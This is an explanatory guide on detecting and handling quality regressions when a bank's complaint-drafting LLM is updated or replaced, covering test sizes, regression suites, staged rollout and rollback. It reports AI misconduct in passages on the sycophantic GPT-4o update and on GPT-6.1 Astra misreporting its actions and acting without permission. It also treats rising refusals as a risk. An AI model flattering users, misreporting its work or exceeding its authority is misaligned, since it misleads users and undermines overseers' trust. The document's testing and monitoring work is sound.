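| 95% to 90% | 430 | 9 |
| 95% to 92% | 1,060 | 22 |
| 95% to 94% | 8,160 | 164 |

A team that tests with only 100 cases would miss a fall to 92% about six times out of seven. Once a team has built the larger set of 1,060 cases, each run on GPT-6 Sol costs about $9.50, assuming 2,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens per complaint.

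The bank may need fewer cases if it sends the same ones each time and compares the results case by case. If an update turns 4% of cases from right to wrong and 1% from wrong to right, accuracy falls by three percentage points, and the bank needs about 435 cases to detect the fall. If 7.5% become wrong and 4.5% become right, accuracy falls by the same amount, but the bank needs about 1,040 cases, almost as many as if it sent different ones each time. It is realistic for 12% of results to change in this way. On a medical exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell by 4.2 points between March and June 2023, while 12.2% of its answers changed.

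Staff corrections can give a faster answer because the team checks 1,000 drafts a day and would reach the required number early on the second day. But reviewers miss some errors, and a sudden run of complaints about an unfamiliar product could lower accuracy even if the model hasn't changed. The fixed set can show whether a change in the model or in the complaints is the more likely cause. The same arithmetic applies when the bank tests a replacement model before adopting it.

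### False alarms

If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a bank that tests once a week should expect two or three false alarms a year, even if the model never changes. If it tests four measures every working day, it should expect about 48, or almost one a week, and staff who investigate that often and find nothing will soon stop investigating.

A stricter threshold is one remedy. At a significance level of 0.1%, a weekly test would give a false alarm about once in 19 years, but the bank would need about 2,300 cases per run instead of 1,060. Keeping the 5% level and repeating the test after an alarm usually takes fewer cases. The bank should also run the baseline several times at the start. If the only baseline run scored unusually well, every later run would look like a decline, and repeating the test wouldn't help.

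Randomness in the model's output causes false alarms too. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the same opinion survey in March and June and found that 27% of its answers had changed. When they gave the survey to each version twice, 2.8% of the March version's answers changed and 7.0% of the June version's did, so most of the 27% was a real difference between the versions. At those rates, the bank could see between 30 and 74 of its 1,060 answers change on a rerun even if the model had not changed.

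Setting the temperature to zero reduces this randomness but doesn't remove it. A provider processes many customers' requests together, and the size of the group can slightly alter the arithmetic for each one. Successive requests may also go to different kinds of hardware. The bank therefore has to measure how much its model's results normally vary on its own complaints before it can say a result is unusual.

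### What Anthropic's own tests missed

Providers test their models far more than any customer could, but they can still overlook faults that users notice. Anthropic reported that three overlapping faults affected its servers in August and September 2025. They were a routing error, a compiler bug, and a faulty setting that made Claude occasionally insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers or make obvious errors in code.

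Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish their reports from the usual complaints and didn't investigate until late that month. Its evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. When complaints surged on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routine load-balancing change. According to its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic announced on September 12 that it had identified the causes, 38 days after the first fault began.

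The invented bank might not have done better. At the routing error's initial rate of 0.8% of requests, a monitor that sent one request an hour would have missed the faulty servers on about four days out of five. Even if the error had ruined every draft it affected, the bank's accuracy would have fallen only from 95% to about 94.2%. Detecting that drop would take about 13,800 cases per run, which is nearly 14 days of complaints.

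The fault also affected customers unevenly. Once a faulty server had handled a user's request, it was likely to handle the follow-ups too, so some customers had a much worse experience than average. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. A bank whose requests kept going to a faulty server might have noticed the problem quickly, while its separate test program found nothing wrong.

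The stray characters would have been much easier to catch. A check for Thai letters in an English reply needs no labelled cases or statistics, and one example is enough to raise an alarm. Anthropic has since added a similar check to its release process. It also promised more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve customers.

Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort on March 4, 2026, because the interface seemed to freeze while the model was thinking, InfoQ reports. This was one of three changes to Claude Code that spring. Another, released on March 26, was meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour. A bug cleared the reasoning at every later turn instead, which made Claude seem "forgetful and repetitive", according to Anthropic's account (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic fixed the bug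 on April 10.

The April 16 instruction to be less wordy limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls, according to LeadDev. A blog post by ice-ice-bear (2026) says one line in the system prompt lowered an evaluation score by 3%. That is close to the drop in the bank's example, which takes more than a thousand cases to detect reliably.

Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March, but neither its evaluations nor its employees' use of the product reproduced the problems at first. Each change affected different users at different times, so together the changes looked like a general, inconsistent decline. The promises of September 2025 evidently hadn't solved this. More sensitive tests of the servers don't help much when the fault is in a product built on top of them, and a test that starts a fresh session can't trigger a bug that appears only after an hour's pause.

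### Tracing the cause of an alarm

When a measure gets worse, the bank should first check its own prompts, settings and software, since it can inspect those directly. If they haven't changed, it can run the fixed set again. If the score is normal but staff are making more corrections, that suggests the complaints or the reviewers have changed. If the score has fallen too and a change detector gave an alarm around the same date, the provider is the more likely cause. The provider could still be the cause if the detector gave no alarm, because the detector can easily miss a fault that affects a small share of requests.

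If the detector raises an alarm but the bank's own measures stay steady, the bank can record the date and carry on. It should still run its probes early, in case the model now treats angry customers differently.

Sending the same cases through a second host can also help locate a fault. At its worst, Anthropic's routing error affected 16% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 on its own API, but only 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock and less than 0.0004% on Google Cloud. A clear difference between hosts would have pointed to the servers rather than the model. The bank should then send the provider the dates and some examples without customers' details. Anthropic says that users' reports of specific changes helped it isolate the faults.

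## Testing a replacement version before adopting it

A bank that knows it will change models can test the new version before any customer receives a letter from it. It builds a regression suite from real cases, runs the old and new versions on it, reads the cases where they differ and adapts its prompts. Then it runs the new version on live complaints without using its drafts, gives it a small share of the work and, if the results are good, the rest. The bank should write down beforehand what result would stop the process at each step, because a team that has spent two months on a migration can usually justify continuing.

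### Building the regression suite

Public benchmarks test models on other people's work, so most of the cases should come from complaints the bank has received, with customers' details removed. Verint, which sells customer-service software, had to replace Claude 3 Haiku in a question-answering system that handles 5.3 million chats a month. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes the tests, which used 400 questions from two public sets and 51 about customer-service documents. The researchers dropped half of the public questions because the models got too few of them wrong to show whether the automatic grader could recognize a wrong answer.

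On the customer-service questions, Verint's main choice, Qwen3-32B, was 9.8 percentage points more accurate than the old model, with a 90% interval from 4.2 to 16.2. Gemma 3 27B had an estimated gain of 0.6 points, and Verint rejected it because the interval included a possible decline in accuracy. The test had so few questions that only a large improvement could meet this standard.

The hypothetical bank already has labelled complaints from its weekly monitoring and can use 1,000 of them to test the replacement. A random sample reflects the ordinary mix of complaints but contains few of the rare ones where mishandling does the most harm, such as reports of fraud or letters from bereaved relatives. The bank should collect those separately and score each group on its own. It should also add every case in which an error reached a customer.

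Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, give good evidence for scoring test cases by group. They asked five models from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family to label comments as toxic or not, using four prompts, and treated each pair of models as an update. Accuracy fell in 58.8% of the combinations of prompt and update. In a set of programmers' discussions, toxic comments made up only 42.5% of the set but accounted for 90% of the new errors. Across all the tests, 10.9% of answers went from right to wrong, so an organization that rejected a version for one such change would reject almost every version.

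The bank should keep the suite on its own systems. OpenAI announced that Evals, its tool for running such tests, would shut down on November 30, 2026. The suite will also be useful for later migrations. Verint, for example, has had to migrate about once a year. *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes how the maker of Tursio, an enterprise search product, built a permanent testbed after analyzing its failures across successive GPT versions.

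The bank should run the old version through the suite first. If it doesn't score close to its usual 95%, something is wrong with the labels or the test software, and the bank should fix that before testing anything else.

### Reading the differences

Each version answers each case three times, and a case counts as right if at least two of those answers are right. One answer per case isn't enough. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) gave two small Llama models 2,000 exam questions ten times each and compared the results with a single run. A quarter of the changes flagged by the single run were within the models' normal variation, and the single run missed 42% of the questions on which the models had reliably changed. Three runs per question gave good reliability. For the bank, six runs of 1,000 cases would cost about $54 at GPT-6 Sol's prices.

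Suppose the old version gets 950 cases right and the new one 960.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 920 | 30 |
| Old version wrong | 40 | 10 |

The new version fixed 40 cases and broke 30. Each of the 30 is a negative flip, a case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. The average still rises because more cases were fixed than broken, so the negative flips can't be seen from the average alone.

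McNemar's test estimates whether the imbalance between fixed and broken cases could be chance. It ignores the 930 cases on which both versions were right or both were wrong:

(40 − 30)² ÷ (40 + 30) = 100 ÷ 70 ≈ 1.4

The result would have to exceed 3.84 to be significant at the 5% level. If the two versions were equally accurate, an imbalance at least this large would occur about 23% of the time, so the bank can't claim the new version is better. To show that a one-point gain is real, the bank would have to label about 5,500 cases, which would take 110 working days.

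The bank doesn't need to show that, especially if the old version is about to be retired. It needs to know how much worse the new one could be. The 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy runs from a fall of 0.6 points to a rise of 2.6. If accuracy fell by 0.6 points, staff would have about six more wrongly sorted complaints a day. Their 150 spare minutes would allow more than 20 minutes for each, so overall accuracy is no reason to stop.

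The 30 broken cases still need attention. They are 3% of the suite, so out of 20,000 complaints a month, the new version would mishandle 600 that the old one handled correctly. It would also fix 800, so total monthly errors would fall from 1,000 to 800, but 600 of those 800 would be new. Reviewers who have learned where the old version tends to go wrong may miss them. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar argument for consistency even when both versions are wrong, because users develop ways of coping with a model's familiar mistakes.

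Someone should read all 30 cases, which takes about an hour and a half. A few will probably have the wrong label. If the rest are spread across products and no one would be badly hurt, the bank can continue. If 20 of them are reports of fraud, the new version would mishandle 400 such reports a month, and the bank should stop, regardless of the average.

A product can get much worse for one group of users even though the provider has improved the model. In *Realtime regression in non-English production voice agents*, a May 2026 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a company that runs telephone agents in Romanian compared a voice snapshot from October 2025 with OpenAI's listed replacement. The company said the replacement spoke worse Romanian and made up facts, once telling a patient that a clinic had a neurology department when the clinic's data listed none. It offered transcripts but didn't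 post them. OpenAI had described the newer snapshot as better at following instructions and using tools, which could be true even if its Romanian was worse. The old snapshot was due to shut down on July 23, and a larger model that another participant suggested cost about three times as much.

### How common negative flips are

An update can make many correct answers wrong while average accuracy barely changes. Echterhoff and colleagues, who were mostly at Apple, trained Llama 1 and Llama 2 for the same tasks. On one multiple-choice test, accuracy rose from 72.74% to 72.91%, yet 10.27% of the answers went from right to wrong. Training a small addition to the new model cut these new errors by up to 40%. The addition learned from the old model's output wherever it would otherwise have been wrong. This method requires the model's weights, which customers of a closed model don't have.

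Cacioli found a similar pattern with stricter measurements. Average accuracy rose by 1.6 points from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, but Llama 3.1 did reliably better on 11.0% of the questions and reliably worse on 10.3%. It improved in law, economics and psychology but got worse in physics. Qwen 3 improved on Qwen 2.5 overall but did worse in law, although the total number of questions it did worse on was no higher than chance could produce.

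It isn't clear whether small updates are safer. Echterhoff and colleagues saw more flips when the gain in accuracy was smaller, but Cacioli saw fewer changes in a minor update than in a move between generations. All these models are small and fairly old, so a bank shouldn't assume the same rates apply to its own model. It also shouldn't skip the test just because the version number has barely changed.

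If the bank could predict which complaints the new version would get wrong, it could keep sending those to the old one. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) tested warning signs such as low confidence or a large shift in the model's probabilities across six updates. No sign worked for every task and update. In three highlighted cases, they sent the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model, and only one case showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 points on a set of 164 programming problems. Many of the signs also depend on internal data that closed APIs don't provide, and the method stops working once the provider retires the old version.

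Ma and colleagues found that 63.8% of the answers that broke were ones the model had given consistently over 20 attempts, so low confidence is not a reliable sign of which answers will break.

### Adapting the prompts

A prompt written for one model may not suit another. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *PromptBridge* that OpenAI's o3 solved 92.27% of a set of programming problems with a prompt meant for GPT-4o, and 98.37% with one tuned for o3. GPT-4o had solved 91.10%, so a customer who kept the old prompt would have missed most of the improvement but done no worse than before. Moving to a weaker model was riskier. Llama 3.1 70B solved 68.70% with a prompt tuned for GPT-5 and 79.47% with one tuned for Llama.

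PromptBridge automatically converts prompts from one model to another. It tunes prompts for both models on a few practice tasks. GPT-5 describes how the two sets of prompts differ, then uses that description to rewrite prompts for other tasks. This raised o3's score on the same problems to 97.15%, and on a harder set from 48.61% to 56.36%. But in a system of several cooperating agents, rewriting the planning agent's prompt for Llama lowered the success rate from 92.07% to 87.20%.

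Other studies suggest that elaborate tuning for one model doesn't carry over well. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) moved tuned prompts among 11 models, and accuracy fell by 1.4% on average compared with the receiving model's baseline. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), 31 of 49 transfers helped and 16 hurt, but the prompt that had helped its own model most made five of the seven other models worse. Verint tried two manual rewrites and two automatic tools on one of its candidates, and none produced a prompt clearly better than the one it had used with Claude 3 Haiku.

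The bank should therefore start with its existing prompt and change only what is needed to fix the broken cases. The output format is the most likely problem. *A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models* reports that instructions about meaning transfer reliably, while rules about output structure and provider-specific formatting need adapting. Verint also had trouble with formatting. It rejected two OpenAI open-weight models that couldn't keep to its required format, but Qwen3-32B followed it once the prompt included examples.

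The bank shouldn't tune its prompt on the 1,000 test cases, because the prompt would then fit those cases better than ordinary complaints. *What Should the Reflector See?* (2026) measured this gap for automatic tuning. On one benchmark, the average gain was 7.7 points larger on the cases used for tuning than on fresh ones. Reviewers can label 200 extra complaints in four working days, and the bank can tune on those. The bank should rerun the whole suite after each serious change, in case the new wording has broken something else.

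The organization should also store each prompt alongside the name of its model. Ma and colleagues found that one update to GPT-3.5 lowered accuracy by 9.6 points with their simplest prompt but raised it with a prompt that included two examples.

The bank allows three weeks for this work. If the replacement still handles an important group of complaints worse by then, the bank should try another model, since prompt changes can't fix everything. In *Gpt-realtime now shows "Deprecated"*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer of scheduling software reported success rates of 98–100% on an old voice model, about 75% on its successor and 0–20% on the one after that. Another team wrote that it spent a couple of weeks moving to a newer voice model and followed the new prompting guidelines, but then went back to the old one. These are also users' own accounts.

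### Testing alignment

A new version can do the bank's work better and still be less trustworthy. In September 2026, OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026, The Wall Street Journal) reported that the model was better than OpenAI's previous models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had or hadn't done, and more likely to go ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

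A customer that tested only the quality of the finished work would probably have preferred GPT-6.1 Astra. The customer would have had no warning from GPT-6 Astra's record either, because that model never exceeded its authority in the OpenAI test described earlier. OpenAI caught the problem this time, but its tests had failed to stop the flattering GPT-4o update in 2025, and it can't test the bank's own prompts and rules.

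The bank should run a separate set of alignment tests on the final prompt. These tests can include the probes it uses for monitoring.

| Behavior | Test at the invented bank | Result that stops the process |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing legitimate requests | Ordinary complaints that mention fraud, threats or abuse | Clearly more refusals than the old version |
| Agreeing with false claims | Complaints that misstate a fee or date shown in the customer's file | The new version accepts more false claims |
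| Honesty about its own actions | Complaints that ask what the bank has done so far, with some checks not yet made | Letters that repeatedly report a check or call that never happened |
| Staying within authorized tasks | Demands for a refund above the limit, in a test copy of the bank's systems | Any unauthorized refund |

Testers should count refusals separately because more refusals can make a model look more accurate. Two of Verint's automatically tuned prompts reduced wrong answers on its own questions, partly by making the model decline more often. The share of "I don't know" answers rose from 2.1% to 7.5% with one prompt and to 6.4% with the other.

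Tests of whether a model agrees with false claims also have to include customers who are right. Otherwise, a model that never changes its answer would get the best score. *Wavering Oracles* (2026) measures the share of right answers that a model abandons when the user suggests a wrong one, and the share of wrong answers that it corrects when the user suggests the right one. The second rate minus the first gives a score called selectivity.

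The bank should look at how often each version abandons right answers and how often it corrects wrong ones, because selectivity, the difference between the two rates, can stay the same when both change. Suppose the old version abandons 10% of its right answers and corrects 70% of its wrong ones, and the new version abandons 30% and corrects 90%. Both have a selectivity of 0.6, but the new version is three times as likely to give in to a customer who is wrong. The bank should halt the adoption in that case, since some customers will learn to insist.

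A test of whether the model stays within its authorized tasks has to make the forbidden action possible. If the model can't issue refunds during the test, the bank won't learn whether it would issue one without authorization. The bank can run the test in a copy of its systems where the refund tool works but moves no money.

Small shifts in these behaviors are easy to miss. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) measured how often agents complied under pressure before and after a change of model. The rate shifted by 3.3 points in one pair of models and 2.5 in another, and did not change significantly in a third. A test of 300 cases would probably miss shifts that small. If the model never oversteps in 300 attempts, however, its true rate of overstepping is probably below 1%.

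### Moving to live complaints

For ten working days, the bank sends every complaint to both versions but shows reviewers only the old version's drafts. Engineers call this a shadow run. It can take place during the four weeks of independent validation, so it doesn't lengthen the 77-day schedule. If the model can also take actions, such as issuing refunds, the bank has to disconnect the new version's tools, or customers might receive the same refund twice.

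The two versions always disagree on a negative flip, so staff can skip the complaints that both put in the same category. If the suite was representative, the versions will disagree on at least 70 complaints a day. Reviewers have time to check 50 of these, preferably without knowing which version chose which category. The bank should stop if they find clearly more broken cases than fixed ones.

The bank's monitoring software can check all 10,000 new drafts. A rise from 100 compensation offers a day to 130 should stop the process until someone explains it. Speed may also matter. Verint rejected Claude 3.5 Sonnet because its median response time on the company's own questions was 1.89 seconds, compared with 1.06 for the old model. The extra delay matters to an employee with a customer on the telephone, but hardly at all to a bank that writes letters.

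Nobody uses the new drafts during a shadow run, so the bank can't tell how long they take to check or how customers react to them. It can learn both from a staged release over two weeks.

| Share of complaints | Working days | Drafts by the new version |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 | 100 |
| 25% | 4 | 1,000 |
| 50% | 4 | 2,000 |
| 100% | From then on | 1,000 a day |

The 5% stage limits the damage from an obvious fault, such as a letter that reveals another customer's details, and one such letter is enough to stop the release. This stage is too small to reveal subtler faults. An update that raised the share of drafts offering compensation from 10% to 13% would add about three offers in two days, too few to notice. At the 25% stage it would add 30 in four days, about three times the usual variation. The bank should assign complaints to versions at random and compare drafts from the same days, so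 that a sudden run of unusual complaints affects both versions equally.

Checking time matters more than the backlog at this point. Suppose the new drafts take 3.5 minutes to check instead of 3. When the new version writes 25% of the drafts, the team needs 3,125 minutes a day, just under the 3,150 it has. At 50%, it needs 3,250 and falls behind by about 30 complaints a day. Because the backlog won't grow at the 25% stage, the bank should stop there if the new drafts' average checking time exceeds the 3.15-minute limit.

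### When the test itself changes

Software can score the sorting exactly, but grading the letters takes judgment, and many teams use another model for it. To check how often such graders make mistakes, three people at Verint graded a sample of answers by hand and compared their verdicts with the automatic ones. On the company's own questions, the best automatic grader passed 90.5% of the right answers but also 37.5% of the wrong ones. At those rates, a real ten-point difference in accuracy between two versions would show up as about five points. Casey and colleagues corrected for this in their estimates, and any bank that uses an automatic grader should do the same.

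The grader can also change or be retired. Verint's grader was Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic retired from its own API on June 15, 2026, about two months after the paper appeared. If a bank graded its old version's letters last year and grades the new version's letters today with a stricter model, the new version will look worse even if its letters are just as good. The bank should save the letters from both versions and grade them all at the same time with the same pinned model. When the grader has to change, the bank should first test the new one on letters that people have already graded.

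The same applies to changes in the tests. In September 2026, OpenAI (2026) updated some of its alignment evaluations after releasing GPT-6 Astra, then also published that model's results on the new versions.

Test cases go out of date as the bank changes its products and fees. A letter that was correct last year may now quote the wrong charge, and a version that quotes the right one would lose marks. Replacing 100 cases every quarter takes two days of labelling. Both versions then have to run on the revised suite, because the old version's score from last quarter is no longer a fair comparison.

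A new version may also drop settings that the old one accepted. Claude models from 4.7 onward reject any request that sets `temperature` to a non-default value, and the API version dated October 21, 2026 removes the setting for every model. A bank that has always used a temperature of zero will get an easily noticed error on its first request to Claude Sonnet 5.5. Once the bank removes the setting, the new version's answers may vary more than the old one's did, which makes repeated runs more important.

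If the bank updates the API version as part of the migration, requests to the old snapshot will also fail wherever they still set a temperature. It is safer to update the API version separately and to keep a working copy of the old model's complete configuration until the new model is running reliably.

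## Rolling back after a bad update

The bank can use its saved configuration to return to the old model within minutes, as long as a host still serves that model. When a fault is in a part of the service that the bank doesn't control, the bank has to wait for the provider to fix it.

### Who can restore what

A provider can restore an earlier version of a model for every customer at once. A customer can return to an earlier snapshot only while a host still serves it, but can restore its own prompts, settings and routing (the rules that send each request to a particular model) at any time if it kept the earlier ones. Programmers do this with version control, software that records every change to a set of files and can restore any earlier state.

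| What changed | Who can reverse it | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| The bank's prompt, settings or routing | The bank | It kept the earlier version |
| The snapshot that the bank calls | The bank | A host still serves the old one |
| The model behind an alias | The provider, or the bank by pinning | An older snapshot has its own name |
| Servers, safety classifiers and hidden settings | The provider or host | The provider recognizes the fault |
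| The prompt inside a purchased product | The vendor | The vendor agrees that it is worse |

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented rollback by a provider is OpenAI's withdrawal of a sycophantic version of GPT-4o. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025) describes screenshots posted by users in which ChatGPT seemed to praise someone for coming off their medication and reassure someone who had saved a toaster instead of three cows and two cats. More worryingly, OpenAI itself said the model also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

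OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company made its April update. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, several reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely, so the weight of each signal shapes how the model behaves. The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

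OpenAI called this an early assessment. OpenAI's earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback, which is consistent with that assessment. Neither account describes an experiment that separates the effects of the changes, so the explanation is plausible but not established.

Before OpenAI launched the GPT-4o update, its standard evaluations looked good, including most of those that tested behavior. Users also seemed to like the update in an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small number of users and compares the results. Some expert testers thought that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. Staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but nobody had told the testers to look for it, and none of the tests required for a launch measured it. OpenAI launched the update despite the testers' concerns, and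 later said that this was the wrong call.

The A/B test was unlikely to catch the fault because it measured users' approval, which the training had just rewarded the model for winning. The hypothetical bank would make the same mistake if it judged a new version by customer satisfaction, because customers seldom complain about receiving compensation they aren't owed.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. Staff monitored the results over the weekend and by Sunday had seen enough to act. Late that night they changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. Paying users waited a little longer than others, according to The Decoder (2025).

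The prompt change alone probably wouldn't have been enough. Interconnects AI points out that the update had introduced new weights, and Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive quoted by The Decoder, suggested that sycophancy trained into a model can't simply be switched off.

OpenAI then changed its launch process. Behavior problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality can now block a launch even when the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B test looks good. The company also added sycophancy tests, planned a trial phase for volunteers and promised to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. Its April 25 release note had mentioned better problem-solving and "subtle changes" to how the model responded, which gave customers little to check.

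Some evidence suggests that OpenAI got better at catching bad updates. In June 2025, it rolled back a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it, because OpenAI's own automated monitoring had detected more flagged content. The update was meant only to improve the length of answers. In September 2026, the company stopped GPT-6.1 Astra before its release.

### Which customers got the bad version

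OpenAI's two accounts discuss only ChatGPT, but some API customers were probably exposed too, through the alias `chatgpt-4o-latest`. OpenAI's *ChatGPT-4o* describes this alias as the GPT-4o model used in ChatGPT. When OpenAI updated ChatGPT on March 27, it made the same model available under the alias. If it did so again in April, customers who called the alias got the sycophantic version and then its predecessor without changing anything.

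The plain name `gpt-4o` pointed to a different model, the snapshot `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`, according to a post in the OpenAI developer forum thread *Why Does OpenAI's API Struggle to Match ChatGPT's Commercial Response Quality*. Customers who had pinned that snapshot should have noticed no change in April. They also did not get the March improvements, which OpenAI planned to bring to a dated model later.

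If the invented bank had used the ChatGPT alias, the bad version would have written roughly 3,000 drafts over about three working days. The bank could have stopped using it sooner by changing one model name, but only if someone had linked the generous letters to the model.

Business users of ChatGPT had less information. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* have entries for April 24 and May 1, 2025, but none for the update or its reversal, so an administrator who relied on them wouldn't have known about either. The notes also don't show whether business users received the update at all.

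### How GPT-4o left ChatGPT, returned and left again

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and seven other models from the consumer version of ChatGPT. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) reports that there was no notice period. Old conversations opened in the nearest GPT-5 equivalent. The older models remained available through the API.

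Many users objected. Some said the change had broken carefully built workflows, and others canceled their subscriptions (TechRepublic, *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*). The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that subscribers to the $20-a-month Plus plan would get GPT-4o back and that the company would watch how many used it. By August 12 it was a default option on every paid plan, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal (VentureBeat, *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*).

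On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) gave a final notice of 15 days that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that newer models now offered the warmth people had missed. If that percentage counts free users, who couldn't select GPT-4o, the share among users who could was higher.

Public pressure kept the model available for about six more months. It worked because many paying customers complained at once and OpenAI was still running the model for its API. A bank shouldn't expect the same result, because few people would campaign for a snapshot that sorts customer complaints well. Developers also protested when Google redirected its dated preview to a newer model in May 2025, but they didn't get the old model back on the Gemini API.

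Popularity is also a poor guide to which version is better. In April, users helped get a flattering version of GPT-4o withdrawn. In August, many of them wanted GPT-4o back, partly for its warmth. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes the model as known for pleasing people. The requests weren't contradictory, since the version that returned wasn't the one from April 25. But a provider that responds to the loudest complaints may restore a model for reasons unrelated to a bank's work.

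OpenAI gave business customers more time. In August 2025, Enterprise and Edu users kept the older models for 60 days and received GPT-5 a week after everyone else, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI is pulling older ChatGPT models following GPT-5 launch*. In 2026, Business, Enterprise and Edu customers could use GPT-4o inside custom GPTs (assistants with their own stored instructions) until April 3, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. That was 64 days after the announcement.

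Enterprise administrators can also delay some new models. OpenAI left GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.3 Instant off by default for them, and kept GPT-5 available for three months after GPT-5.1 arrived. But when OpenAI added GPT-6 to Enterprise chat in October 2026, it applied the existing access setting for GPT-6 Sol and offered no new preview period. Administrators who had already allowed GPT-6 Sol had to act to block GPT-6.

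Rolling back an update is harder than delaying it. Administrators can turn on older models only while OpenAI still offers them, according to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*. Turning off a new model also interrupts work in progress. For example, OpenAI warns that if an administrator turns off GPT-5.5, staff can't continue chats they started with it until they choose another model.

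### The bank's own procedure

OpenAI finished rolling back its update about four days after fully releasing it. The hypothetical bank can roll back much faster because it only has to change its own configuration, but it has to settle beforehand who makes that decision and on what evidence.

It should agree on a threshold for rolling back before the new version goes live. It might roll back if drafts offer compensation at least 120 times a day for two days in a row, up from the usual 100, or if a single letter reveals another customer's details. It also needs a trigger for the kind of doubt that OpenAI overruled. If two experienced reviewers separately say that the drafts feel wrong, someone should read 50 of them that day, using the team's spare time.

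One named person decides whether to roll back, with a deputy for holidays, and neither should need approval from the team that chose the new version. Each day of waiting adds 1,000 suspect drafts, so when a measure passes its threshold, the bank should roll back unless that person writes down a reason to wait. An unnecessary rollback does little harm while the old version is available, although the bank temporarily loses whatever the new one had fixed.

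The switch should be one change in one place, and it has to restore four things together: the model's name, the prompt, the settings and the code that reads the answers. The simplest way is to store all four as a numbered release and record that number with every draft, so the bank can later find every draft a particular release produced.

Changing the prompt first made sense for OpenAI, which needed a day to restore the old model. It makes less sense for a bank that can switch back to its old model in minutes, because a prompt written in a hurry is itself untested.

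Next, the bank checks that the old version still behaves as recorded by running its regression suite of 1,000 cases and comparing the result with the stored score. The provider may have changed its servers since the bank last relied on that version. If the old version used to get 950 cases right and now gets 900, the cause is probably outside the model, and the bank should switch to its fallback. If the fault is dangerous, such as letters that leak personal details, the bank should stop sending drafts immediately and run this check before resuming.

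The bank may have little time to roll back. With the notice OpenAI gave for GPT-4.1, it would have only 15 days between completing the move and losing the old model. If a fault appears only in a weekly test, the bank would have about two chances to catch it while it could still roll back.

### Rereading what the bad version wrote

Rolling back doesn't correct letters that customers have already received. Suppose the daily checks miss the fault and the bank's weekly test catches it after five working days. By then the new version has written 5,000 drafts, and rereading them at 3 minutes each takes 250 hours.

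The reviewers would need 100 working days to do this in their spare time. Seven temporary staff could do it in about five. Each day sooner that the bank detects the problem saves 50 hours of this work.

If the bank knows what went wrong, it can reread far fewer letters.

| What the bank rereads | Letters | Staff time | Working days, in spare time only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every letter from the five days | 5,000 | 250 hours | 100 |
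| Letters that offer compensation | 650 | 32.5 hours | 13 |
| A random sample | 300 | 15 hours | 6 |

Reviewing the 650 letters that offered compensation is the right choice if the new version was making 130 offers a day instead of 100. About 150 of those offers would be unwarranted. The random sample of 300 letters is better if the bank suspects a fault but can't tell which letters are likely to have it. Even if none of the 300 has the fault, as many as 50 of the 5,000 letters could still have it. The bank might accept that risk for a clumsy tone, but not for letters that disclose someone else's account.

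A reviewer has already approved all of these letters, so the rereaders should know exactly what to look for, or they will probably miss the same things again. They should start where the bank can still prevent harm, with payments that haven't gone out and customers who may be about to act on wrong advice.

### When rollback doesn't work

**The old version is no longer available.** ChatGPT users who preferred GPT-4o to its successors could not switch back to it after February 2026. Migrating to a replacement can also limit rollback before the old version is retired. OpenAI is replacing custom GPTs with plugins in many Enterprise workspaces, with a standard retirement date of December 11, 2026. Once a team migrates a GPT, the original becomes read-only, so the team can't keep improving it if the plugin turns out to be worse. It would be better to test the plugin on real work while the original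 is still in use.

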